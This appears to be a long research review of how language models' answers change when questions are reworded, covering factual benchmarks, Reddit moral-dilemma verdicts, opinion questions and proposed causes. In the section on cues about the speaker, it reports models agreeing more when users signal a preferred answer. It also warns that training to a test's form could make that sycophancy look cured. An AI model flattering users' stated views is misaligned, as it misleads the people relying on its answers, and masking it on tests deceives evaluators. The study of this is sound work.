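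The drop in average accuracy on GSM8K also suggests that some rewordings were faulty. Accuracy fell by 3 to 6 points for all 13 models, even though their scores on the original problems ranged from 63% to 95%. If sensitivity to wording were the main cause, the strongest models should have lost much less than the weakest. But a rewording that leaves out a number or changes a condition would make all of them fail. Familiarity with the original wording could have a similar effect, since these benchmarks have been public for years and may have been in the models' training data. Faghih and colleagues point out that memorisation can't be the whole explanation, because models also succeed on rewordings after failing on the original.

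Faulty rewordings affect every-wording accuracy the most. For GPT-4.1, accuracy fell from 38% on the original wordings to 25% on every wording for SimpleQA, from 76% to 59% for TruthfulQA, from 94% to 70% for GSM8K, and from 94% to 85% for MATH-500. The 24-point drop on GSM8K is the largest, although GSM8K is one of the sets where the majority verdict changed least. Faulty rewordings could account for much of that drop.

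The published numbers for conflicting answers are also hard to reconcile. If GPT-4.1 solved 94% of the problems in the original wording but only 70% in all wordings, at least 24% must have had mixed results, yet the same paper's main table gives 15%. For Qwen-3 0.6B, the detailed tables imply conflicts on about 65% of GSM8K problems, against 47.6% in the main table. The two calculations may have used different numbers of wordings, which would be enough to produce such a gap. The mismatch rates are the better figures to rely on because they agree with the detailed counts of gains and losses.

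### Multiple-choice tests

*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment with four-option multiple-choice questions. GPT-4o mini wrote five rewordings of each of about 53,000 questions from six benchmarks covering school science, reading comprehension, common sense and academic subjects. The researchers gave all six versions of each question to 34 models, kept the options in the same order, and took the option number to which each model assigned the highest probability as its answer.

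On average, a model chose more than one option for 15 to 30% of the questions, depending on the benchmark, and three or four options for less than 6%. These figures are based on the answers themselves, so unlike Faghih's verdicts, they include switches from one wrong answer to another.

The average includes six models, out of 34, whose scores are almost identical on every benchmark and close to the 25% that guessing would give. They presumably picked the same option number whatever the question, which would make them perfectly consistent. If so, the other 28 models must have changed their answers on roughly 18 to 36% of questions.

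Rewording also lowered accuracy for most models. On MMLU, a benchmark of 57 academic subjects, 28 of the 34 models scored higher on the original questions than on the rewordings, five scored about the same and one scored lower. Lunardi and colleagues describe the decline as significant but give no overall figure for its size. Their averages over all models show 54% accuracy on the rewordings. On the original questions, accuracy was 59% if every benchmark counts equally and 55% if benchmarks are weighted by their number of questions. So the average drop was probably between roughly 1 and 5 points, similar to the shifts Faghih and colleagues found.

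The count of 28 models makes the effect sound larger than it is. The researchers built 1,000 versions of each benchmark by randomly choosing one wording of each question, then checked where the score on the original questions fell among the 1,000 scores. Because a benchmark has thousands of questions, these scores differ very little from one another, so even a small advantage for the original wording puts a model in the group that got worse.

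The ranking of the models barely changed. Lunardi and colleagues measured this with Kendall's tau, which takes every pair of models and subtracts the share of pairs that changed order from the share that kept it. The result was above 0.9 on all six benchmarks, which means that at most 5% of pairs swapped places. Someone choosing between a strong and a weak model can therefore trust a benchmark that uses a single wording. However, the models' average accuracy ranged from 24% to 87%, so a stable ranking was easy to achieve, since a shift of a few points can only reorder models with similar scores. A stable ranking also doesn't show whether a particular answer would change if the question were reworded.

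Lunardi and colleagues checked their rewordings less thoroughly than *Same Question, Different Answers* did. They inferred the quality of the rewordings from the pattern of results, such as the equal average accuracy on the first and last rewording, and left manual checks for later. They also instructed GPT-4o mini to complete any sentence fragment "in a natural way". This was risky for HellaSwag, a benchmark that supplies more than a quarter of the rewordings, because its task is to choose the best continuation of a short text. If GPT-4o mini has already completed the text, a different continuation may fit best. Some of the changed answers could therefore be reasonable responses to a changed question.

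### How far this applies to current models

All the models in these two studies are out of date. The best performer in Lunardi's test was a Mistral model from November 2024, and the strongest in Faghih's was GPT-4.1, from 2025. The percentages describe how those models behaved, not the error rates of chatbots in late 2026. With any model, an average can stay the same while individual answers change, because of how averages work. Finding out how many answers change in a current model requires new measurements.

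The closest recent test is *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google, 2026), which gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy. One is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with one initial question and three close variants. The five best models answered 96 to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but they averaged 86% when a family counted only if the model was right every time.

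According to Faisal (2026) in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, a model passes a family of four questions only if it answers each one correctly on all four attempts, or 16 times out of 16. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest both on single tries (97.8%) and on whole families (92.4%). Google's Gemini 4 Carbon passed 80.5% of families, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 passed 73.7%, and the weakest model passed 18.6%.

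A drop from 97.8% to 92.4% is small for such a strict rule. If each of Astra's answers had an independent 97.8% chance of being right, it would get all 16 right in only 70% of families (0.978^16). Its errors must therefore cluster in a small number of families. Astra can answer the questions in these families too, though not consistently, since the five best models all scored 100% on the lenient version of the family measure when given four tries.

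The exam doesn't estimate how often these models fail on ordinary questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept an initial question only if at least one of five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, got it wrong at least once in four attempts. The models would get far fewer questions wrong in an everyday mix of easy ones. According to Faisal, the human raters also made mistakes, averaging 90.8% on a single attempt, which was lower than any of the five best models.

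Kelly and colleagues attribute 73% of the wrong answers to visual perception. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that the main errors of this kind were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). He also reports that 316 of the questions include an image and 228 are text only. Even if every remaining error came from a text question, text questions would have produced, on average, only about half as many wrong answers each as questions with an image. The 86% figure is therefore too pessimistic as a guide to the reliability of written questions and answers.

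The family score also doesn't measure paraphrase inconsistency, because it combines exact repeats with variants. A model can fail a family by answering the same question differently on its third attempt. The variants may change the objects or the layout as well as the wording, which can make a question harder and give it a different correct answer. A model can therefore make a mistake on a variant without contradicting itself, for example by counting four mugs correctly but miscounting seven.

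Leading models can be quite inconsistent even when a question is repeated word for word, at least when it involves images. For *VIALS-AA* (2026), Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, ran 161 tasks about scientific images three times each, with the same wording. The leader, Gemini 4 Carbon, was right all three times on 103 of them (64%), and GPT-6 Astra on 101. Many of the other tasks may have been too hard. But models that solved similar numbers of tasks at least once differed greatly in how many they solved every time.

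The best evidence on how strict paraphrases of written questions affect models' answers on facts and maths still comes from GPT-4.1 and older models. It gives some reason to expect that today's models are consistent on school maths, which GPT-4.1 had nearly mastered, but inconsistent on questions close to the limits of what they know. So even if a model is consistent on easy questions, it would be risky for someone asking about an obscure date or an unusual drug to assume that a different wording would have brought the same answer.

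## Opinions, values and moral dilemmas

No reference book can settle whether university should be free, or which of two flatmates behaved badly. If a model answers yes under one wording and no under another, researchers can't say which answer is wrong, as they could if it gave two dates for the same treaty. They can still count how often the answer changes, so they can use the flip rate and pairwise agreement, but not any-wording or every-wording accuracy, which require a known correct answer.

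"It depends" may be the best answer to a question about opinions, values or a moral dilemma, and a test that allows only yes or no forces a model to pick a side even on a close call. It is also hard to rewrite a story about a quarrel without changing the question, because almost any detail might affect who was to blame.

### Judging quarrels from Reddit

The most detailed evidence comes from van Nuenen and Sachdeva, who used 2,939 posts from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict in their own lives and ask strangers whether they were in the wrong. Four models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B) judged each post. They could blame the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or ask for more information. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 11 altered versions of each post, and the four models gave 129,156 verdicts on these, in addition to about 35,000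 on the originals.

| Change to the post | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Altering a trivial detail, such as the weather | 6.9% |
| Removing one sentence | 7.9% |
| Adding one irrelevant sentence | 8.1% |
| Adding a remark that blames or defends the narrator (six versions) | 9.1–12.1% |
| Removing Reddit terms but keeping the first person | 21.3% |
| Retelling the story in the third person | 27.3% |

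The small edits in the first three rows changed 7.5% of verdicts on average. Since the average repeat disagreement was 8.3%, van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that these edits had no more effect than chance.

That comparison understates the effect of the small edits. The 8.3% is the share of posts on which three verdicts on the same text were not all identical. A flip means that one new verdict differs from the most common of the three, which happens less often by chance. If a model gives one of two verdicts with probabilities p and q, three verdicts fail to match with probability 3pq, but a fourth differs from the majority with probability pq(1 + 4pq), which is between one third and two thirds as much. Judging an unchanged post once more would therefore have produced a "flip" in roughly 3 to 5.5% of cases. The flip rate after small edits was somewhat higher, at 7.5%, and the gap is clearer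 for GPT-4.1, at 7.3% against an expected 1.3 to 2.6%, so the edits probably had a small effect.

Some of that effect may be legitimate. One edit removed the narrator's age, height and weight, which could well matter in a post about body image. Two reviewers checked 100 altered posts and both found the central conflict intact in all of them, but one noticed unintended changes in 19 posts and the other in 8.

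### Is a story in the third person the same story?

The two rewrites in the last rows of the table changed 24.3% of verdicts on average, far more than chance would. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva attribute this to the narrator's point of view, but one of the rewrites keeps the posts in the first person and only removes Reddit terms, turning "AITA for saying spousal love is conditional?" into "Am I at fault for saying spousal love is conditional?" That rewrite changed 21.3% of verdicts, and moving to the third person added only six points.

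Much of the effect may come from the instructions, which changed along with the story. The models chose between the forum's own labels, such as "You're the Asshole", for the original posts, and between labels such as "At_Fault" and "Not_At_Fault" for the rewritten ones. The instructions explained the forum's labels in terms of fault, but the ordinary meanings differ. For example, someone who forgets a friend's birthday is at fault without being an asshole. So the 24.3% combines the effects of a new text, new labels and a new prompt.

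Even with identical instructions, a retelling in the third person would not be a strict paraphrase. In one post, the narrator says an ex-boyfriend gave them a gaming chair and, after the breakup, told them to keep it. Readers of the first-person version have only the narrator's word for this and may suspect that the memory is self-serving, whereas the third-person version presents it as established fact. Gemini also had instructions to use "clear and neutral language", which can remove anger or remorse that readers would notice in the original. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge that such rewrites can change how much intent or responsibility a reader infers.

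Some of the changed verdicts could therefore be sensible. After the rewrites, models blamed only one side less often and blamed everyone or no one more often, as one might expect after reading a calmer account. But a user who is embarrassed about a quarrel and presents it as a friend's would expect the same verdict. Retelling is best treated as framing, which may reasonably change a verdict, though a change of pronoun alone is not a good enough reason.

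### Which verdicts change

Verdicts that blamed no one changed 54.0% of the time, and those that blamed everyone changed 50.6% of the time. The rates were lower for verdicts that blamed the narrator (29.8%) or the other party (8.9%). This order makes sense, since cases with no clear culprit are harder to judge.

The percentages are doubtful. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva report that 55.6% of the original verdicts blamed the other party and that 12.4% of all verdicts flipped. But if the verdicts blaming the other party flipped 8.9% of the time and all the others at least 29.8% of the time, the overall rate would be at least 18%. Elsewhere in the paper, the rate for verdicts that blamed no one is 30.2%.

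Many of the changes would matter to the person asking. In 58% of flips, the model went from blaming the narrator to clearing them or the reverse. The rest changed who else was blamed, for example from "everyone" to "the narrator". Reversals made up 28% of flips for GPT-4.1 and 78% for Qwen2.5, so models with similar flip rates could differ greatly in how often their verdict on the narrator changed.

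One post shows how a single sentence can do this. The narrator's girlfriend often gets anxious after having caffeine. When she asked him to make her Earl Grey, he asked whether she was sure and tried to change her mind, and she felt judged. He ended by asking whether he was wrong to question her decision. Three of the four models blamed no one, and one blamed the girlfriend.

Gemini then replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here." The change was meant to produce answers in his favor, but three of the models now blamed him. Claude called him "paternalistic", and DeepSeek wrote that he should have respected her autonomy.

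The edit tells the reader something about the man's attitude, so it isn't a paraphrase, and people may judge someone more harshly if he admits no doubt. But his later confidence is a poor reason to reverse the verdict, because the question was whether he did wrong over the tea, and the edit changed nothing about that. The researchers chose this extreme case as an illustration. Across all posts, adding such a self-defence changed 11.0% of verdicts and made models blame the narrator only 1.9 percentage points more often.

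### The same story with different instructions

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also tested 100 unaltered posts with different instructions. When the models had to explain their reasoning before giving a verdict instead of afterwards, 22.8% of verdicts changed. Moving the instructions from the user's message to the system prompt, where an app's developer puts standing instructions, changed 22.5% of verdicts on average. The figure was 39% for GPT-4.1 and 11% for Claude.

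Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that instructions matter more than the way a story is told. The figures do not quite support this, because the samples differ. The researchers chose the 100 posts so that each of the four main verdicts, as judged by GPT-4.1, made up a quarter. Posts where the other party is to blame produce the steadiest verdicts, and these are much rarer in this sample than in the full collection, so one would expect more flips whatever changed.

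In a further test, the models received only the story, with no request for a verdict, which is closest to what happens when someone confides in a chatbot. A model judge sorted the free-form replies into the same categories, and 55% of them differed from the original verdict. That figure is probably too high, since the judge chose the same category as a human reader only about half the time. It was much better at telling whether a reply blamed the narrator at all. In a larger sample of 1,200 posts, some of them altered, models blamed only the narrator in 38.2% of cases when they had to give a verdict first, but in 9.2% when they could reply freely. A user who asks for a verdict may therefore be judged much more harshly than one who just tells the story.

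### Short questions of opinion

Reworded opinion questions are closer to strict paraphrases because they contain no story to distort. In *Measuring LLMs’ Sensitivity to Paraphrased Opinion Prompt*, Alhetelah and Ahmad (2026) asked five models 200 questions about technology, public policy, work and education, each with five rewordings. The models had to answer "Yes", "No" or "Neither" at temperature 0. The researchers then calculated how often a model's answers to a question matched its most common answer to that question.

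DeepSeek Reasoner scored about 91%, Gemini 2.0 Flash between 90 and 91%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet about 90%, with GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B lower. A score of 91% means that, on average, 0.45 of the five answers to a question differed from the most common one. The share of questions with conflicting answers could therefore be anywhere from 15% to 45%, rather than 9%. It would be 45% if each of those questions had only one differing answer, and 15% if the differing answers were as concentrated as three possible answers allow.

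Chance-corrected agreement (Cohen's kappa) separates the models more clearly. It was 0.665 for Claude, 0.642 for Gemini and 0.638 for DeepSeek, but only 0.312 for Llama and 0.307 for GPT-3.5. Llama and GPT-3.5 probably gave one answer, presumably yes, to nearly every prompt. They agreed with each other on 92.9% of the prompts.

Some of the inconsistency must come from rewordings that change the question's meaning. The paraphrases of a question about whether higher education should cost students nothing include "Should governments eliminate tuition fees for university-level education?" and "Would it be fair to make university education accessible without financial burden?" Someone could think it fair to remove the financial burden through grants and still want to keep tuition fees. One of the researchers checked all 1,000 rewordings alone, and the study never repeated a question word for word,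 so it is unclear how much of the remaining 9 or 10% is due to wording.

A small test of newer models gave similar or better results. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5 each gave the same verdict on both versions of at least nine of ten moral scenarios. With only ten pairs, the margin of error is around 20 percentage points. Verdicts also varied on up to 7 of the study's 100 scenarios when the wording stayed exactly the same, so one mismatch in ten could easily be chance.

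### "Should" and "should not"

If a model agrees that someone should do something, it should disagree that they should not do it. Elkins and Chun tested this in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) with 14 dilemmas and 16 models. In one dilemma, a repairman can't afford surgery that might save his daughter from permanent disability, and he has just finished a job at a store that would be easy to rob. The models had to agree or disagree with "He should rob the store" or with its negation. Each model judged each statement 30 times at temperature 0.7.

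Elkins and Chun count a model as endorsing an action if it agrees that the action "should" be done or disagrees that it "should not" be done. A consistent model would endorse the action at the same rate under both wordings.

| Models | All dilemmas, "should" | All dilemmas, "should not" | Robbery, "should" | Robbery, "should not" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four small open-weight models | 24% | 77% | 52% | 100% |
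| Eight US commercial models | 25% | 34% | 40% | 98% |
| Four Chinese models | 37% | 21% | 25% | 41% |

Across all dilemmas, small models mostly answered "disagree" to both the "should" and the "should not" statements. They agreed with 24% of the "should" statements and 23% of the "should not" statements, so their disagreement with a "should not" statement about robbery doesn't show that they favour robbery.

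Rejecting both statements can be coherent, because an action may be permissible without being a duty, but two people who read 198 of the responses in full found only one that took this position. They also found that 39 of the 102 responses counted as endorsements (38%) did not endorse the action, and in 25 of those the model's explanation opposed it. The models had to choose "agree" or "disagree" before explaining their choice, and in 13% of all the responses the explanation contradicted the choice.

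Averaged over the 16 models, the figures in the table give an endorsement rate of about 28% for "should" and 42% for "should not". Based on the human readers' classification, the rates were 34% and 26%, so the gap is smaller and in the opposite direction. These corrected rates are rough because they come from so few responses.

The simple count matched the human readers much better for the commercial models, so their results are harder to dismiss. The US models' endorsement of the robbery rose by 58 points, although their average over all dilemmas rose by only 9. In the medical dilemmas, the commercial models' endorsement fell from 41% to 7%. As with the factual questions, opposite changes partly cancel out in the average.

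Another test changes what happens if the user does nothing. In *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026), a friend can kill a badly injured deer to end its suffering. In one version, the friend waits for the user's instruction, and the question is whether to have the friend do it. In the other, the friend is about to do it, and the question is whether to stop them. Someone who wants the deer's suffering to end should answer yes to the first question and no to the second. A model that answers no to both gives conflicting advice, because the deer is left to suffer in the first version and killed in the second.

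Across 218 such pairs, the share of answers that favoured the same outcome ranged from 44% for Gemma-3-12B to 84% for Llama-3.1-70B. Most inconsistent pairs of answers were two refusals to act, but Gemini 2.0 Flash more often chose to act both times. The two versions are not paraphrases, and saying no twice is not necessarily a mistake. Many people see a moral difference between causing a death and failing to prevent one, and someone might also think the decision belongs to the friend. But a model with no such principle would just be giving advice that depends on which option happens to be the default.

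### How consistent are people?

*Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (Moore, Deshpande and Yang, 2024) was an early comparison of models with people. The test covered about 8,000 questions on 300 topics, including paraphrases, related questions on the same topic and translations from English into Chinese, German and Japanese. The study found the models "relatively consistent", more so on uncontroversial topics such as Thanksgiving than on controversial ones such as euthanasia. Models with further training to follow instructions were less consistent than those trained only to continue text, and their consistency varied by topic, as it did among the 165 people in the study. According to Yang in Stanford HAI's *Can AI Hold Consistent Values?*, large models were sometimes more consistent than people.

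Chidichimo, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Societies Benchmark*, repeated part of this comparison with newer models. They used the recorded answers of 64 people from the earlier study, each of whom had answered five yes-or-no questions on one topic. They applied a set of rules to exclude 19 of the 108 paraphrase pairs because the meaning had changed, for example where "everyone" replaced "citizens". People gave the same answer to both questions in the remaining pairs about 85% of the time. Llama 4 Scout did so about 90% of the time, and the other eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, did so every time.

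The perfect scores show that the models rarely contradict themselves within one reply, but they give little evidence about whether two users who ask in separate conversations will get the same answer. With 108 pairs and 27 topics, each set of five questions must have consisted of one question and four rewordings of it. The models received all five in a single request and returned a list of answers, so each model could compare the wordings before answering.

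The 15% of human answers that differed do not measure the effect of wording alone either, because people also misread questions, lose interest and change their minds. In another part of the benchmark, people rated an identically worded personality statement twice and gave the same rating only about 73% of the time. Those ratings had five levels, however, which leaves more room for small changes than a yes or no.

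Chidichimo and colleagues want to know whether models can stand in for people in surveys, so they count perfect consistency as a failure to imitate humans. But someone who wants advice has no reason to prefer an adviser who contradicts himself as often as survey participants do. The figure for humans is useful mainly as a reminder that not every inconsistency is a defect peculiar to machines.

### Why the results differ so much

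The tests differ in what the researchers changed, how the models could answer and how hard the cases were.

| Test | What changed | Possible answers | Consistent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chidichimo and colleagues | Wording, with all versions in one request | Yes or no | 90–100% |
| *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* | Wording, in separate requests | Two | 90–100% |
| Alhetelah and Ahmad | Wording, sometimes with a change in meaning | Three | About 90% for the best three models |
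| Van Nuenen and Sachdeva, small edits | One sentence or detail | Five | 92.5% |
| Van Nuenen and Sachdeva, retellings | Style or narrator, labels and prompt | Five | 75.7% |
| Lee and colleagues | What happens if nobody acts | Yes or no | 44–84% |

Consistency is lowest where the two versions differ most in meaning, so part of the variation in consistency reflects differences between the questions rather than unstable models. Measured consistency also depends on the number of possible answers. A model that moves from "everyone is to blame" to "the narrator is to blame" is inconsistent if there are five possible verdicts, but consistent if the only question is whether the narrator did wrong.

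The choice of cases can have just as large an effect. Lee and colleagues kept only scenarios on which a model gave conflicting answers when told to reason like followers of different moral philosophies. The tested models refused to act in both versions of these scenarios 30% of the time on average, but only 12% of the time on a random sample of the discarded ones. The models, question format and scoring were the same, so a researcher can more than double the measured bias by selecting harder dilemmas. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, by contrast, all five models agreed on 79 of the 100 scenarios, which suggests that many were easy.

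The models also differ in age. Those that judged the Reddit posts date from 2024 and early 2025, while most of those with perfect scores came out in 2026. Newer models may well be steadier, but these tests can't show that, because everything else changed too.

None of the studies gave a current model two strict rewordings of the same real-life story in separate conversations, with identical instructions and exact repeats of each. Such a test would come closest to two friends describing the same quarrel to a chatbot. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's small edits are the nearest substitute, and they changed verdicts a few percentage points more often than chance. Because these edits kept nearly every word of the post, two people telling the story in their own words would probably get different verdicts more often than that.

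## Why the wording changes the answer

The simplest explanation for a changed verdict is that the model was already close to giving the other one, so the small shift in probabilities that any rewording causes was enough to change the answer. Researchers have also pointed to uneven recall of facts, hints about what the user wants to hear, and rounding errors on the server. These causes can act together, and most of the evidence for them comes from the models' answers rather than their inner workings.

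### Near-ties

Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, describes near-ties with a formula. The study put 20 moral dilemmas to ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in many formats, with 1.35 million requests in total. Ratings on numerical scales first supply a model's stance θ, which runs from −1 (strongly for keeping a moral rule) to 1 (strongly for breaking it for the greater good). A yes-or-no question then comes in two versions that push in opposite directions. The model endorses breaking the rule with the probabilities

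σ((θ + m)/s) and σ((θ − m)/s),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. Here m is the strength of the push, and s is how gradually the answer moves from no to yes as the stance changes.

With m = 0.2 and s = 0.1, a model that slightly favours breaking the rule (θ = 0.1) endorses breaking it 95% of the time under one version and 27% under the other. If the model strongly favours breaking it (θ = 0.8), both figures are above 99%, although the push from the wording is just as strong. A test that contains only clear-cut dilemmas can therefore make a model look insensitive to wording when it isn't.

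If near-ties matter, edits should change the verdict more often on posts where a model gives different verdicts when asked again. To check this, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva had each model judge 200 of their Reddit posts 15 times at temperature 0.4. They calculated normalised entropy from 14 of the verdicts and counted flips against the remaining one, so that no verdict was used in both measures. The correlation between entropy and flips ranged from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek V3.

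The paper's abstract has a higher range, 0.37 to 0.71, with no explanation there or in the main text of which analysis produced it. Calculating entropy and flip rates from the same verdicts would inflate the correlation, so the higher range may come from an earlier calculation that did this, though that is a guess. The lower range is safer, and squaring it shows that entropy accounts for only 5 to 24% of the variation in flip rates between posts.

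This modest link is weaker evidence about wording than it looks. Flips include disagreement that would occur if the same text were run again, and entropy measures that same disagreement, so the two would be correlated even if the edits had no effect. For posts with an entropy of 0.4, the fitted curves predict a flip rate of 35 to 55%. If the verdicts fall into two categories, that entropy means a split of about 65 to 35, and two verdicts on the identical text would differ about 45% of the time, so chance alone could produce those flips.

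At an entropy of 0.05, the model's answers split about 98.5 to 1.5, so two runs on the same post would differ only 3% of the time, but the predicted flip rate when the post is edited is 15 to 25%. The edits, which include the retellings with changed labels, therefore have their clearest effect on posts where the model hardly varied.

That doesn't rule out near-ties, because a low temperature hides them. If a model gives two verdicts probabilities of 84% and 16%, the second appears in fewer than 2% of answers at temperature 0.4. Repeating the question would make the verdict look settled, but a rewording that moved the probabilities to 60% and 40% would produce the second verdict about a quarter of the time. Near-ties probably explain many flips, but measuring the underlying probabilities would test this better than repeating the question at a low temperature.

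### Uneven recall

Faghih and colleagues propose that a model may have learned a fact but produce it only under some wordings of a question. They suggest that equivalent questions set off different internal activity, which leads to different associations. They think this mechanism is likely but did not look for it inside a model.

Their evidence is that any-wording accuracy is often well above accuracy on the original wording. They rule out lucky guesses because there are so many possible answers, but a model usually guesses from a much smaller range. A model asked for a minor painter's birth year might get the decade right and pick a year within it at random, which gives it a 10% chance of being correct. If its guesses are independent, it has a 61% chance of getting at least one right over nine wordings (1 − 0.9^9). Temperature 0 doesn't prevent this, since each new wording can produce a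 new guess.

One way to measure the role of luck would be to ask the original question as many times as there are rewordings, at a temperature above 0, and count how often at least one answer is right. There would be good reason to credit the wording only if the rewordings did better. Faghih and colleagues describe repeated sampling as complementary to their approach and do not make this comparison.

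The majority answer is a stricter test, because the guesser in the example would get five or more of nine wordings right less than once in 1,000 questions. By this test, GPT-4.1 could recall some facts that it had failed to give under the original wording, since its majority answer was right on 7% of the SimpleQA questions it had first got wrong. A correct answer under only one wording of nine is weak evidence that the model knows the fact.

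Some apparent failures of recall may also be near-ties between answering and declining, since several models declined more often after rewording.

Studies of a model's internal activity could help separate these possibilities. In *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026) examined one small model as it processed 54 moral prompts. They used software that lists the most active neurons (the model's individual computing units) with machine-written descriptions of what each responds to. About 5% of the listed neurons had descriptions related to ethics, and some of the most prominent groups reflected the setting of the story instead. The researchers suggest that everyday vocabulary may determine which associations dominate, and that the answer follows from those associations.

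This is only a hypothesis. A story about a railway would probably activate railway neurons whether or not they affected the verdict, and Dasdan and colleagues did not alter any neurons to see whether the answer changed. They also kept just one response per prompt, so they could not separate the effect of the prompt from chance.

### Cues about the speaker

Takayama, Ohagi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Effect of Question Wording Variations on Answer Consistency*, compared four ways of rewording yes-or-no questions. Suppose the original is "Is this plant poisonous?" A synonym gives "Is this plant toxic?", and an antonym gives "Is this plant harmless?", which reverses the correct answer. An agreement-seeking version might be "This plant is poisonous, isn't it?", and a stronger one "This plant is poisonous. You agree, don't you?" (These examples are invented.)

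Many of the models became more likely to answer yes when the question sought agreement, and they did particularly badly with antonyms. The first result looks like sycophancy, because the added phrase signals the answer the user expects. The second may not be sycophancy, since someone who asks whether a plant is harmless may have no opinion about it. A model that tends to say yes would answer yes both when asked if the plant is poisonous and when asked if it is harmless, whatever the user believed.

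Some models instead lean towards "no". *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found this in an earlier generation of models, whether "no" meant agreeing or disagreeing with the question. Huang measured such habits by asking a model both whether it approved of an action and whether it opposed it, and by changing which option came first. On a scale where 1 is the largest possible bias, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had a bias of 0.91 towards "no". The word itself accounted for 0.70 and its place in the list of options for 0.21.

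OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna showed almost no pull on that test. But with reasoning turned off and the options labelled A and B, it leaned by 0.42 towards the option that approved the action, whichever letter that was. A model can therefore look balanced on a test that only compares "Do you approve?" with "Do you oppose?" and still be biased.

In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) tried to isolate the effect of the user's expectation. Parikh asked 106 models about 20 choices between two reasonable options, such as Luna or Willow for a cat's name. Half the questions proposed the first option and half the second, so that a model's own preference would cancel out. A fixed habit of saying yes would also affect all phrasings equally. The table gives the average share of answers that agreed.

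| Neutral question | Neutral | Ending in "right?" | Ending in "maybe?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Is Luna the better choice?" | 48% | 41% | 68% |
| The same, after naming both options | 31% | 29% | 59% |
| "Should I go with Luna?" | 71% | 54% | 75% |

On average, "Luna is the better choice, right?" got less agreement than the neutral question, which seems to contradict Takayama and colleagues' result. The age of the models may explain the difference. In Parikh's test, GPT-3.5 Turbo agreed 4 points more often when the user added "right?", while GPT-6.1 Sol agreed 28 points less often. Claude models went from agreeing 7 points more often to 39 points less often. However, this trend depends on which neutral question is used for comparison. When it was "Should I go with Luna?", both old and new models agreed less after "right?".

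The newer models still respond to what users want. When the user wrote "I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?", agreement rose in 105 of the 106 models, by 24 points on average. GPT-5.6-Luna agreed 28 points less often after "right?" but 48 points more often after the user stated a preference. These models seem to react against a particular form of question. Parikh warns that if developers trained models on requests of this form, a test using the same form would make sycophancy look cured.

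Both studies trace some of these tendencies to training. Takayama and colleagues found signs of them in models that had learned only to continue text, and in text a remark ending in "isn't it?" is often followed by agreement. Later training can strengthen these tendencies. In OLMo 3.1 32B, whose developers publish its intermediate versions, stating a preference raised agreement by 19 points before the later training and by 42 points after a stage that teaches the model to favour one of two answers.

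Agreeing with a stated choice isn't always a fault. The owner's preference is a good reason to call the cat Luna, but not to call a plant harmless. These cues are also framing, so they can't explain why two neutral paraphrases get different answers. Cues about the speaker could explain that only if they were subtler, such as formality or dialect, which neither experiment varied.

### Rounding and server load

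Setting the temperature to 0 removes the random choice of tokens. *Hallucinations Live in Variance* (2026) concludes that any remaining variation between paraphrases must come from the model's "internal pathways", but this doesn't follow when the model runs on a company's servers.

Thinking Machines Lab showed in September 2025 that the number of requests a server processes together, which users can neither see nor control, can change how the server rounds its sums. The differences are tiny, but a long reply involves hundreds of choices between tokens, and when two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks. The model then continues from a different text. The result may be a harmless change in wording or, if the token determines the verdict, a different answer.

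This causes repeat disagreement, not paraphrase inconsistency, but researchers can mistake it for an effect of wording. It seems too small to explain most of the effect of rewording on factual answers. In the repeat tests by Faghih's group, answers at temperature 0 changed between right and wrong in at most 4.9% of cases, whereas rewording changed GPT-4.1's verdict on 13.9% of the SimpleQA questions. A company can also update a model or its settings between two questions, so Huang treats the model version and the date as part of what the experiment measures.

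### Are larger models steadier?

Faghih and colleagues compared six sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 3, from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Larger versions were generally more consistent. In the main results, the mismatch rate averaged over the four benchmarks fell from 18% for the smallest version to 9% for the one with 14 billion parameters, and was 10% for the largest.

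Accuracy explains part of this. The largest version solved 94% of the GSM8K problems in their original wording and the smallest solved 63%, so the largest had fewer uncertain answers that could change. On SimpleQA, even the largest versions got no more than 5% right, and the smallest had the lowest mismatch rate because it was almost always wrong.

Larger models also seem to answer more consistently when the same question is repeated. In *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2026) asked models identical multiple-choice questions repeatedly. Small models typically answered 50 to 85% of the questions consistently, and medium-sized ones appeared to do much better. Some of small models' apparent sensitivity to wording may therefore be chance, at least at temperatures above 0. Training also matters, since the small models that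 *RoParQ* (2025) trained for consistency matched much larger models without that training.

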